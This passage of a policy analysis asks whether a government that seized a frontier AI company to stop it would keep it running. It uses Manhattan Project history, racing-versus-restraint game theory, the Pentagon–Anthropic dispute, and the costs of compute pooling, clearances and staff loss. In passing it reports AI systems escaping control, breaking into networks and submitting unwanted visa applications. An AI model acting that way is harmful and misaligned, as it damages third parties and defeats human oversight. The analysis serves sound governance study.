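Roosevelt had approved the program partly as insurance against Hitler. The war with Japan gave officials a reason to continue, but they never had to decide formally that it was sufficient, and nobody asked Roosevelt to approve the program again as a way to attack Japan.

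Officials also worried about having to account for the money. According to Patterson (1945), a War Department memo, Congressman Albert Engel said he would demand an investigation unless he found out more about the spending. Szilard recalled that James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told him Congress would want to know what it had got for $2 billion. Ord calls this a terrible reason to drop a bomb, and suggests that it was a sunk cost fallacy, vanity or electoral calculation. Bayesian Investor Blog's *The Manhattan Project* (2022), a review of Groves's memoir, finds a hint in the memoir that Truman would have faced awkward questions if he had not used the bomb. The reviewer doubts that this decided the matter, and the evidence is fairly thin. Szilard opposed Byrnes, and the remark he reported concerns the use of the bomb more than its completion. Still, Engel did threaten an investigation,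 and a bomb that ended the war would have helped officials justify the spending.

Groves had no reason to consider stopping. He later said that Stimson had told him to produce the bomb as early as possible to end the war, and to save even a single day where he could. Anyone on the project who foresaw a delay was to telephone Groves directly. After the Trinity test, Oppenheimer suggested using the uranium meant for the Hiroshima bomb to make several bombs of the more efficient design. Groves refused, as Wellerstein recounts, because it would have taken time. The orders to hurry came from above, though, and an equally driven officer ordered to close a project might have closed it quickly.

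Few people were in a position to object. *Bush’s Letter to Roosevelt* (Bush, March 1942) named the only five men considering questions of policy: the vice president, Stimson, General George Marshall, the chemist James Conant and Bush himself. Bush also told the atomic scientists not to discuss or suggest policy. By April 1945, according to Groves, the president had allowed the project to tell seven members of Congress its general purpose. Reports to the president came back to Groves, who kept the only copies.

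Secrecy explains why Congress was silent better than it explains what the scientists did, since most of those who knew enough to object kept working. By the end of 1944 the scientists at Los Alamos seem to have realized that Germany would not be the target, and only one of them, Joseph Rotblat, left. The Franck Report and Szilard's petition, the best-known protests from inside the project, came in the summer of 1945 and concerned how the government should use the bomb.

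The Soviet Union gave officials a reason to continue the project after the war. In his April memorandum, written before the first bomb test and while Germany was still fighting, Groves listed what the United States should do after the war, including improving the bomb, controlling the world's uranium and thorium together with Britain, and doing enough basic research "to retain our present lead in the field". He also reported that American agents had been watching Soviet attempts to spy on the project since early 1943.

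Historians disagree about how much concern with postwar power over the Soviets mattered. Martin Sherwin, in *A World Destroyed* (1975), traced this concern back to Roosevelt's atomic policy during the war. Barton Bernstein argued the same year that Truman inherited an assumption that the United States would use the bomb when it was ready, and saw little reason to question it. Bernstein considered the effect on the Soviets a bonus. Ord, who relies heavily on Richard Rhodes's histories of the bomb, treats avoiding an invasion of Japan as the main reason for using it and advantage over the Soviets as a less noble one.

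The dispute over why the project continued matters to anyone who hopes to design a takeover that ends in a halt. If officials continued because of an assumption they never examined, a review on a fixed date might have interrupted the project. But if they wanted the bomb for its effect on the Soviet Union, they would probably have held the review and voted to continue.

No such review took place, because no official body had the job of asking whether to stop. In 1942 the five-man policy group had recommended expanding the work. A smaller committee planned military policy, and Groves was its executive officer. Outside scientists and industrialists reviewed the technical work. In June 1945 a panel of four physicists, asked how to use the bomb, considered whether a harmless demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender and concluded that it would not.

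The lack of a committee to review whether the project should continue is easy to document, but its effect is harder to show, since Roosevelt or Stimson could have raised the question at any time. A more specific fault was that Groves controlled much of the intelligence on which the answer depended. He set up the project's own intelligence group in late 1943, and Goudsmit's findings went to him. Groves was therefore responsible for building the bomb while also being the main judge of whether Germany was still building one, and he set a standard of proof that only the occupation of Germany could meet.

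German officials did ask in 1942 whether a bomb was worth the cost, and they decided against a crash effort. They had not yet built any plants, and they thought nobody could finish a bomb in time to affect the war. By the time the Americans learned they had no rival, they had built most of their plants and expected a bomb within a year.

### The slump after the war

The project still had a military use while Japan was fighting, so it is hard to say that its justification had lapsed. The period after Japan announced its surrender on August 15, 1945, is a better test, because the United States had no enemy left to bomb and knew of no rival close to building an atomic weapon.

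The project shrank quickly. More than 10,000 workers left at the end of the war, many of them operators at Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee. Oppenheimer resigned as director of Los Alamos that autumn, and many of the senior scientists went back to universities. In April 1945 Groves had planned to spend $892 million in the year starting that July, though he expected savings if the war ended early. Monthly spending for that year added up to about $356 million, 40 percent of his plan. Wellerstein attributes the decline to uncertainty about the future and to Congress, which took until 1946 to decide who would control atomic energy.

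Without a war to win, officials let a working project run down, but they never ordered a halt or dismantled its most important plants. Employment began to rise again in late 1946, shortly before a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over from the Army.

The stockpile also grew slowly at first and then quickly. According to figures the government later declassified, the United States had the parts for 9 bombs in mid-1946 and 13 a year later, very few for an industry that had cost $2 billion. By mid-1948 it had 50. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the American total passed 290 the next year, when Truman also ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. The stockpile peaked at more than 31,000 weapons in 1967.

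The revival began before the Soviet test, so the test cannot have caused all of it. Relations with the Soviet Union had been getting worse since the war, and improved bomb designs needed less of the scarce plutonium and uranium. The revival was possible because the slump had left the plants, the uranium supply and much of the knowledge in place. The work had drifted for about a year, and people who wanted it to end could easily have mistaken this for the beginning of a stop.

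### How much carries over to AI

Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, objects to treating the bomb program as a model for applied science in general. He finds that calls for "a new Manhattan Project" were rare during the Cold War and became more common after it. Ord thinks people who work on AI can learn from the case, but he points out that the world is not on the brink of total war, that AI is not itself a weapon, and that companies rather than national programs may do much of the work. He treats the history as a similar case that offers useful warnings but not a guide to follow.

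A seizure meant to stop AI would differ from the Manhattan Project most importantly in its purpose. Roosevelt gave the Army the project to get a bomb built, and everyone from Groves down would be judged by whether they built it. Officials who took over an AI company to stop it would, at least at first, get credit for stopping it. They would also have a reason to stop, because they would have justified the seizure by the danger of the work, whereas the men who ran the bomb project had only lost one of their reasons to continue.

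The project had something closer to a reason to stop in 1942, when its physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that it would not, and continued. They were right, but they were checking the danger of a bomb they were building themselves. AI companies today usually check the dangers of their own systems too.

The war also makes the Manhattan Project weaker evidence about AI. Stimson had good reason to worry about even a day's delay when thousands of people were dying every day, and spending fell far below plan once the war ended. A government at peace would be under less pressure to continue, unless its officials saw competition with China as a kind of war.

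A bomb is useless until it is finished, so stopping in 1944 would have left Groves with huge factories and nothing to show Congress. A frontier AI company already has working systems that millions of customers use. A government could forbid training more capable ones and still keep the systems it had seized, so a halt would waste less than abandoning the bomb would have.

The pressure to justify the cost would depend on how the government acquired the company. If it paid shareholders hundreds of billions of dollars, a legislator like Engel would ask what the public had got for the money, and officials would find it hard to answer that they had bought the project in order to halt it. Confiscation without payment, as Ackerman proposes, would remove much of that pressure, though it would create many other problems.

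Other differences make the case more worrying. After the war, the bomb project slowed partly because its people went home. Staff departures would do much less to slow a company whose AI systems did most of the research, so stopping the work would require someone to give an order and enforce it, which nobody did at Los Alamos.

American officials running an AI project would also find it harder than Groves did to rule out a threat from rivals. Groves accepted that Germany had no bomb only after Allied troops had occupied its laboratories and seized its uranium and physicists. American officials will not be able to search China's data centers that way. They also already know that Chinese companies are building frontier AI, whereas the German program turned out to be small. An official who required the same proof about China could always find a reason to keep going.

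## What a government would want from an AI project it controlled

Officials who took over a frontier AI project would have three reasons to keep it running. Its systems would be useful to the military and the intelligence agencies. A rival state might gain a decisive advantage if the work stopped. And the department in charge would lose budget, staff and standing if the project closed. An agency can get military value from an existing model, but staying ahead of a rival normally means training the next one.

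### Military and intelligence value

American security agencies already use frontier AI for important work. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, has used a special version called Claude Gov since March 2025. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by January 2026 Claude Gov's usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations.

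Cyber capability is probably the largest part of this value at present. A model that finds unknown flaws in software helps an agency break into foreign networks and repair its own. The Cairo Review cites reports from June that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks. It adds that Anthropic had placed engineers inside the agency to help. Officials who destroyed such a model's weights would take away a tool their colleagues were using.

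Halting training would harm the military less than destroying the weights, because it could keep using the existing models. The state could also run those models without much help from their developer. Anthropic cannot see directly how the Pentagon uses Claude Gov and has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy there. Military value is therefore a strong reason to preserve a project's weights, but a weaker reason to keep training.

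During a halt, the government's reason to want a better model would probably grow stronger, because software owners would repair the flaws that the seized model could find and foreign models would improve. An agency that was content with the seized model in the first month might ask for a better one a year later.

### Racing and restraint as a game

Fear of a rival gives a government a more direct reason to keep training. Suppose two governments each decide whether to race or to restrain their AI projects without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the value of each outcome to one of them.

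| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 1 |

If the rival shows restraint with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Restraint is the better choice if *p* exceeds one half. A government will therefore stop if it is fairly confident that its rival will, and race otherwise, although both would prefer that everybody stopped. Game theorists call this a *trust dilemma*.

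If the value of racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 1 + 4*p* and stopping is worth 4*p*, where *p* is the probability that the rival stops. Racing is always worth more, so a government races even if it is certain that its rival has stopped. Both governments therefore race and get 1 each, when they could have had 4 each by stopping. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, and better information about the rival would not solve it.

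The two games differ only in whether winning alone is better than a world in which nobody races. If officials seized the project out of alarm, their preferences should move toward the trust dilemma, because people who have just watched AI systems escape control will put a lower value on winning with such systems. But they would have learned nothing about what China would do. If they thought China had a 30 percent chance of stopping, the expected payoff would be 1.2 for restraint and 1.6 for racing, so they would keep the project going even though they feared it.

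### The argument of *The Manhattan Trap*

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They adopt two assumptions that supporters of a race already make. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, which would have to include a way around a rival's nuclear deterrent. The other is that states are well informed, act rationally and put their own survival first.

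If both assumptions are true, they argue, winning is worth much less than it seems. A rival that expected to lose its deterrent might attack before the project was finished. A system able to overwhelm any army would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. It would probably have to improve very quickly to get that far ahead of every other system, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. Even if its makers did control it, the few people in charge would have decisive power over their own country.

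In their numerical example, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, both racing 1 and restraining alone 0. (Their printed table seems to swap two of these values, but the intended order is clear from the text.) With these values, restraint is the better choice when the chance that the rival restrains exceeds one in nine. This is why they think an agreement could work even if inspections were far from perfect.

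The main weakness is that the ranking depends on how likely the dangers are, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is. They suggest that any non-negligible probability is enough, but in one of their own examples, 10 percent isn't. The United States is close to superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it goes ahead. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers equally bad. A state that puts survival first will take the smaller risk and go ahead. It would stop if inspectors convinced it that the chance of a Chinese project was only 5 percent, but the assumptions don't guarantee a figure that low.

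### A model in which self-interest favors a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, includes the size of the danger in its model. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. Pausing slows a state down but makes its win safe if it still comes first. If the winner has raced, there is a 15 percent chance, a rough estimate based on surveys of AI researchers, of a catastrophe that lowers each state's payoff by *C*.

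A state will join its rival's pause if

*C* ≥ *W* / (1 − *s*) × (1 − *e*^(−*B*)) × *L* − 1

and will pause even while its rival races if

*C* ≥ *sW* / (1 − *s*) × (*e*^*B* − 1) × *L* − 1

Here *s* is the chance that a winner that raced avoids catastrophe (0.85), and *L* is the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice. *B*, the speed a state gains by racing, equals (1 − *s*) / *σ*, where *σ* is uncertainty about the technology.

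For two evenly matched states, the formulas give these thresholds:

| Conditions | Both race if *C* is below | Both pause if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage, low uncertainty (*W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, the states are in a trust dilemma. In the first row, a joint pause becomes possible only if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, and certain only if it is almost nine times as bad. Many people would put the ratio for human extinction far above nine, but an official who expected the catastrophe to be a costly accident might put the ratio below one.

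In the model, a state with a large lead has more reason to pause. If the frontrunner has a 90 percent chance of winning and the other conditions match the first row, it will pause even against a racing rival once a catastrophe is about as bad as a safe win is good, while the laggard will race until *C* reaches about 3.7. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion". It seems to suggest that officials who seized the world's leading project could reasonably stop it even if rivals kept racing.

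But pausing in this model means developing AI more slowly and carefully, not halting. In this example, the pausing state still has a 67 percent chance of beating a rival that races. Even when both states pause, one of them eventually wins. The frontrunner can pause because it still expects to come first.

Suppose instead that a state that stops cannot win. In a winner-takes-all contest, a state then never gains by stopping alone, however terrible the catastrophe, because its rival will finish the work and run the same 15 percent risk. Both states may still have reason to keep to a joint halt. If a world without superintelligence is worth half as much as a safe win, neither state gains by breaking the halt once a catastrophe is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a safe win is good. When stopping means a real halt rather than a pause, the game becomes the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman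 describe, and the officials in charge of a seized project again need to know what their rival will do.

Roussel and colleagues believe that governments have come to see losing control of AI as more harmful since 2023, and they cite open letters, polls and the creation of AI safety institutes. The break-ins by AI systems in the summer of 2026 presumably strengthened that view. But most of the evidence Roussel and colleagues cite is about what researchers and the public believe, or what governments did to study the risk, and little of it shows how a defense official would weigh a catastrophe against losing to China.

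### What the department in charge would gain

Both models treat a state as a single actor. Roussel and colleagues admit this is a simplification, and note that a governing party that faces an election every four years may favor short-term decisions that go against the country's long-term interest. A department that ran a seized project would also have its own interests.

A small change to the first game shows how much they could matter. The national payoffs stay at 4, 3, 1 and 0, but the department gains an extra benefit *b* whenever the project runs. It will now stop the project only if the chance that the rival restrains itself exceeds (1 + *b*) / 2. If *b* is 0.5, the department must be more than 75 percent sure that the rival will restrain itself, compared with 50 percent without the extra benefit. If *b* is more than 1, the department prefers to race even when it is certain that the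 rival has stopped. A private benefit just over a quarter as large as the value of mutual restraint can therefore turn the country's trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma for the department.

If the department's budget and reputation instead depended on keeping the project closed, *b* would be negative. At −0.5, a 25 percent chance that the rival would show restraint would be enough for the department to keep the project closed. Below −1, it would do so whatever the rival did. People who want a takeover to end in a halt may find the department's incentives easier to influence than China's intentions.

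Nobody has measured *b*, and it could change as the project develops. The concentration of power that Katzke and Futerman warn about is bad for the public, but it might appeal to an ambitious official inside the project. But an official who restarted a project that the government had seized as dangerous would take much of the blame if it went wrong again. A cautious official might fear that blame more than losing a budget.

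### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best-documented recent case of what American officials want from frontier AI. The dispute was over how widely the military could use a finished model. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told the company to drop all its restrictions on Claude and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

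On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic representatives. According to an account that the US District Court for the Northern District of California treated as undisputed, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had other vendors, and none of them would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a *supply chain risk*, which would bar it from working with the Pentagon or its contractors. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

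Amodei refused and pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other Claude as essential to security. On the day of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk.

Two federal courts have since reached different results. On August 27 the district court in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. The judge noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic immediately after punishing it, and that the government was still discussing Mythos with the company. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department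 Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the courts applied different statutes. The California judge read the statute in her case as requiring a bad motive, while the appeals court held that a reasonable fear that the model would fail was enough under the other statute.

The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. It does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18. Morse thinks the full court will probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,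 2026).

The dispute partly supports premise 2, because senior officials wanted to use a capable model more and would not let its developer limit that use. Both threats were about how the Pentagon could use Claude, and neither would have stopped Anthropic from training a successor. An outside body with the authority to halt a state-run project would have a larger veto than the one Hegseth rejected. The Pentagon also feared that Claude might refuse to cooperate during active operations, which could cost lives. An official with that worry would see an interruption of service as a danger in itself.

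In another respect, the dispute counts against the premise, because the government ordered its agencies to stop using a system that Hegseth had praised three days earlier. But the Pentagon had other suppliers and, according to the judge, kept negotiating with this one. Officials who had seized the country's most capable project might have no comparable replacement, and would find that project harder to give up.

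Neither side in the dispute claimed that Claude was escaping human control. Anthropic was concerned about reliability and civil liberties, and the Pentagon was concerned that a supplier might restrict its product. If officials seized a company because its AI systems were breaking into networks, they would have a reason to halt the project. Hegseth had no such reason, so the case shows only how the Pentagon values AI that it isn't afraid of.

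Security officials also disagree among themselves. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former national security officials asked the full court to rehear Anthropic's case (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). Part of the argument for rehearing was that the company's position strengthens America's global lead in AI. So even some of the Pentagon's opponents in this case want the United States to stay ahead.

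The dispute also showed that a government might seize an AI company to use its systems rather than to halt its work. Futurism quotes Alex Karp, the chief executive of the defense software company Palantir, predicting that AI companies would bring about nationalization if they took people's jobs and also rejected the military. Officials who seized a company for that reason would want to use its systems immediately.

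### Calls to race

Some official advice has openly favored racing. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project dedicated to "racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". Katzke and Futerman wrote that December that the idea had not yet had much influence on American policy. They thought that most policymakers wanted a general technological lead over China, and that this was possible without a race to superintelligence.

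A government with that more moderate aim could be harder to persuade to halt the project. An official who expects AI to bring a useful advantage, but neither world domination nor extinction, rejects the assumptions of *The Manhattan Trap* and need not accept its conclusion. Such an official would see moderate benefits and moderate risks in training the next model, and would probably approve it.

The commission made its recommendation before the incidents of 2026. In late September, after those incidents and OpenAI's second pause, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. His view matters more than the commission's because a seizure would probably need his approval.

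But a president who holds that view is unlikely to order a seizure meant to stop AI. If one happens, either Trump will have changed his mind or someone else will be in office. His statement is therefore good evidence that a halt is unlikely in the near future, but much weaker evidence that a government alarmed enough to seize a company would keep it running.

### Restricted release and responsibility for incidents

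Companies and officials have both shown some restraint over models with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic chose not to release Mythos to the public, and offered it only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software. In June the government ordered a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, a version that Anthropic had made for the public, because it believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic thought the problem too limited to justify broad restrictions, and that many of the details remain classified or disputed.

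The Fable 5 case shows that American officials will act quickly, and without a settled legal procedure, against a frontier company's commercial interests when a model worries them. Of these cases, it is the closest to an intervention made in alarm. But the restriction limited who could use a finished model, and the government did not have to give up anything it was using itself.

Restricted release can make a model more valuable to the state. If everyone could use Mythos, software owners would find and fix the flaws in their software, and the NSA would have fewer left to exploit. An agency that wants a hacking tool for itself therefore has a selfish reason to support the same restrictions as someone who fears misuse. An executive order that Trump issued in June invites companies to give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before release, which has a similar effect. Officials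 can use that time to look for dangers or to be among the first to use a new capability.

Jay Clayton of the Super Intelligence Force wants developers to report incidents and take responsibility for them. He said of AI systems that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." MeriTalk reports that after Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during testing, officials told the company to help those affected, repair their systems and prevent it from happening again.

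This was a mild response to a minor incident, so it is weak evidence of how he would respond to a serious loss of control. His approach also relies on the developer and the government being separate. After a takeover, the state would be responsible for what the AI systems did, and the officials deciding whether an incident was serious enough to report might want the project to continue.

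## Whether a state-run project would be faster or slower

Premise 3 of the critics' argument is that the state can run a seized project at least as fast as its owners did. Officials may be unable to do this even if they want to. The state could use more computers than any single company has, but it would probably lose some of the staff, and its own rules could slow down those who stay.

### Pooling the computers

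Suppose the leading company has a quarter of the computing power that American frontier companies use. If officials took over all of those companies and combined their computers, the new project would have four times as much computing power as the leader had. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. If it grows by a factor *g* each year, a sudden increase by a factor *k* is worth

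months of growth = 12 × ln *k* / ln *g*

With *k* = 4 and *g* = 5, this comes to about ten months. The pooled project would start with the computing power the leader would otherwise have reached ten months later.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) implies slower growth. Belfield thinks a training run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's is possible by 2030. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, so that would mean growth of about 3.7 times a year over seven years. The table shows how the gain from pooling depends on the growth rate and on the leader's share, which is assumed rather than measured.

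| Leader's share of domestic computing power | Increase from pooling | Gain at fivefold yearly growth | Gain at 3.7-fold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 2 times | 5 months | 6 months |
| One quarter | 4 times | 10 months | 13 months |
| One tenth | 10 times | 17 months | 21 months |

These are months of growth in computing power, which equal months of AI progress only if computing power is what limits research. If better methods produce half of each year's progress, ten months of growth in computing power are worth about five months of progress. If the project lacks good ideas or good researchers, many of the extra chips will add little. Computing power is more likely to be the limit as AI systems take over the research, because a project with four times as many chips can then run roughly four times as many AI researchers.

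The calculation also treats all chips as interchangeable. Google designs its own chips, while other companies rely heavily on Nvidia's. Engineers would have to adapt code written for one kind before it ran well on the other. The data centers are also far apart. A pooled project could probably divide thousands of small experiments among them quite soon, but one enormous training run across all of them would be much harder.

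Pooling the companies' chips would increase the project's computing power only once, and the state would then have to keep buying chips as fast as the companies would have. If the project's computing power grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, while the leading private company's would have grown by a factor of five, then after two years the project would have no more than that company would have had without the takeover.

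Taking over the leading project would not give the government other developers' computers. Belfield proposes a five-phase joint project between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would absorb the remaining frontier developers only in the fourth phase, after a pilot and a gradual increase in investment. He says that building this and the other institutions he proposes may take years or decades. Barnett and Scher list how a national project could bring in other developers as a question that still needs research.

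### Customers, money and rivals' methods

A state project could move chips from serving customers to research. A company can cut customers off quickly. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that a government order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and forced the company to disable its two most capable models for everyone. If half of a project's chips serve customers, moving them would double the computing power for research, equivalent to another five months of growth at a fivefold yearly rate. But the project would lose the income that pays for the chips, and taxpayers would have to replace it.

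Public money would probably speed up a project less than Belfield expected in 2024. He wrote that frontier training runs would soon be too expensive for almost any company, because by 2030 they would require cumulative investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's record share offering suggests that private investors can still supply very large sums. As long as they do, public money would mostly replace private money.

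Priority access to chips and electricity could help more. Officials could use the Defense Production Act to put the project's chip orders ahead of everyone else's, though this would not increase chip production. Electricity is harder to redirect. Belfield estimates that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need 5 gigawatts, about as much as a city of a million people uses.

A government that took over several companies could also combine their methods. Each company keeps its best training techniques secret, so rivals use time and chips solving the same problems. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much sharing would help. The leading companies are usually only a few months apart, so one company's secrets probably can't save another more than a few months.

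### Foreign staff

A government could take over the computers more easily than the people who build frontier AI, many of whom come from abroad. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a finding by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that in July 2023 roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The companies don't publish their own figures. More broadly, 57 percent of computer and mathematical scientists with doctorates who worked in the United States in 2023 came from abroad, according to National Science Board data that the Association of American Universities quotes.

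Researchers from China would be the hardest to keep on a secret project, and many have settled in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed a group of Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 of them, the vast majority, were still at American institutions, and 41 of those worked for companies. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that Meta's AI staff joke that new hires should know two languages, the company's programming language and Mandarin.

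These figures overstate how many people a state project would have to exclude. A foreign-born researcher may be an American citizen who is eligible for a security clearance, and a foreign-educated one may always have been a citizen. The defense industry already depends on immigrants. A 2022 report cited by the Association of American Universities found that more than half of the science and engineering doctorate holders in American defense-related industries were foreign-born.

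The Commerce Department's order of June 12 briefly imposed a stricter rule. It required a license before any foreign person, even one inside the United States, could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* pointed out that many foreigners work on frontier models at all the major companies, so such a rule might make it illegal to develop the models. The department lifted the controls on June 30 after negotiating with Anthropic, and the company's other models had stayed available throughout, so the episode doesn't show how far a lasting rule would slow the work.

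A lasting rule would create a queue of license applications. According to Just Security, each application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work until the government decides. The government's policy is to deny Chinese nationals licenses for technical data about weapons, which could keep them out of tests of whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

### Clearances

Defense contractors currently wait an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with security clearances. The paperwork to open the case takes 20 days, the investigation 97, and the decision 126. A first Secret clearance takes 197 days. If everybody on a seized project had to stop work for 243 days, or about eight months, the wait would cancel more than three quarters of the ten-month gain from pooling.

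Official figures look better, partly because they leave out the slowest cases. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) puts the investigation stage for the most sensitive jobs at 60 days for the fastest 90 percent of cases, down from 157. But the backlog of investigations grew from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year. A few thousand AI researchers would add little to a backlog that large, and officials could move them to the front of the queue.

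The council estimates that about 80 percent of workers start before the final decision, after a preliminary check of their forms, fingerprints and the most informative records. That share includes people in much less sensitive jobs, and only about half of the agencies had supplied data the quarter before, so it may be considerably lower for work on secret AI systems.

The strictest checks need not cover everyone. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study on protecting model weights, says in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that most lab work doesn't require direct access to a frontier model's full weights. Only small groups would have to work under extreme isolation. Just Security recommends a similar arrangement, with simple screening for most employees and the most rigorous checks for the few who could move the weights or disable a model's safeguards. This would let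 officials keep most of the staff at work while they investigated the rest.

The length of the clearance delay depends partly on what officials want. To move quickly, they could grant temporary access and limit the full investigation to a few people. If they wanted the work to stop, they could apply the ordinary rules to everyone, which would delay it for months without an order to halt.

### Resignations

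Officials can waive their own rules, but they can't order researchers to stay. Some might leave on principle, and others would leave because of lower pay, a remote site or limits on what they could publish. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would go to work at a startup if they had to live in rural North Dakota.

The government has few people of its own who could replace a leading lab's researchers. The Institute for Progress notes that the median age of federal scientists and engineers is over 45, while many of the people building and testing today's most capable models are in their twenties and almost none work for the government. The median age on the Manhattan Project was 25, so the state has recruited young scientists before. But that was in wartime, and no private company was competing to hire them to build an atomic bomb.

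The delay caused by resignations depends on how much of the research people still do. Suppose half of the researchers leave. If people do all of the work, a year of research takes two years. If AI systems do 80 percent of it and people do the rest, the project loses 10 percent of its output, and a year of research takes a little over 13 months. The loss would be larger if the people who left had decided which experiments were worth running, because the AI systems might then run the wrong ones.

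### Contracts, courts and compartments

Federal purchasing rules can hold up technology projects for years. The Pentagon awarded JEDI, a cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, to Microsoft in October 2019. Amazon challenged the award, a judge stopped the work in February 2020, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021. A seized project that had to buy its chips under these rules would quickly fall behind. But Congress could exempt the project, which could keep using its existing contracts in the meantime.

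The owners could also sue. President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in April 1952 to keep them producing during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ended the seizure less than eight weeks later. A court could return an AI company to its owners just as fast. The private race would then resume, and the company would have lost a few weeks and perhaps some staff. If the courts let officials stay in control while the case continued, a lawsuit would do little to slow the project.

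Compartments divide a secret project so that each person knows only their own part. Other rules add approval steps. AI Frontiers reports that after Edward Snowden's leaks, the National Security Agency began requiring two authorized people to approve decisions involving sensitive data. There is no good estimate of how much such rules would slow AI research. A pooled project would gain most from combining different companies' methods, and the rules would do the most harm there if they forbade researchers to discuss their work.

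### The balance of the two effects

Davidson and Hadshar, in their Forethought research note, think that centralizing American AI development could either speed it up or slow it down. They say pooled computing power would speed it up, but more bureaucracy and less innovation could slow it down. China might also try to slow the project, for example by blockading Taiwan, where the most advanced chips come from. They do not estimate the size of these effects or claim to know which would be larger.

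When several companies compete, the pace of innovation depends on the best-run one, and nobody needs to know in advance which one that will be. A single state-run project depends on the managers the government appoints. If they are only average, the project could waste much of its extra computing power.

Davidson and Hadshar add that a faster American project could reduce racing, because a larger lead over China gives the United States more time to slow down later. This works only if the people running the project are willing to use up that lead and China does not speed up enough to erase it.

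Clearances, lawsuits and resignations would probably do most of their damage in the first year, while engineers would need time to make the pooled computers work together. A state project might therefore start slowly and later move faster than the private companies had. For that to happen, the government would have to take over most of the leading companies, keep most of their researchers and continue to buy chips at the rate the companies did. Seizing one company would not guarantee any of these conditions, so premise 3 is much weaker in that case.

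### What stopping only the leader would buy

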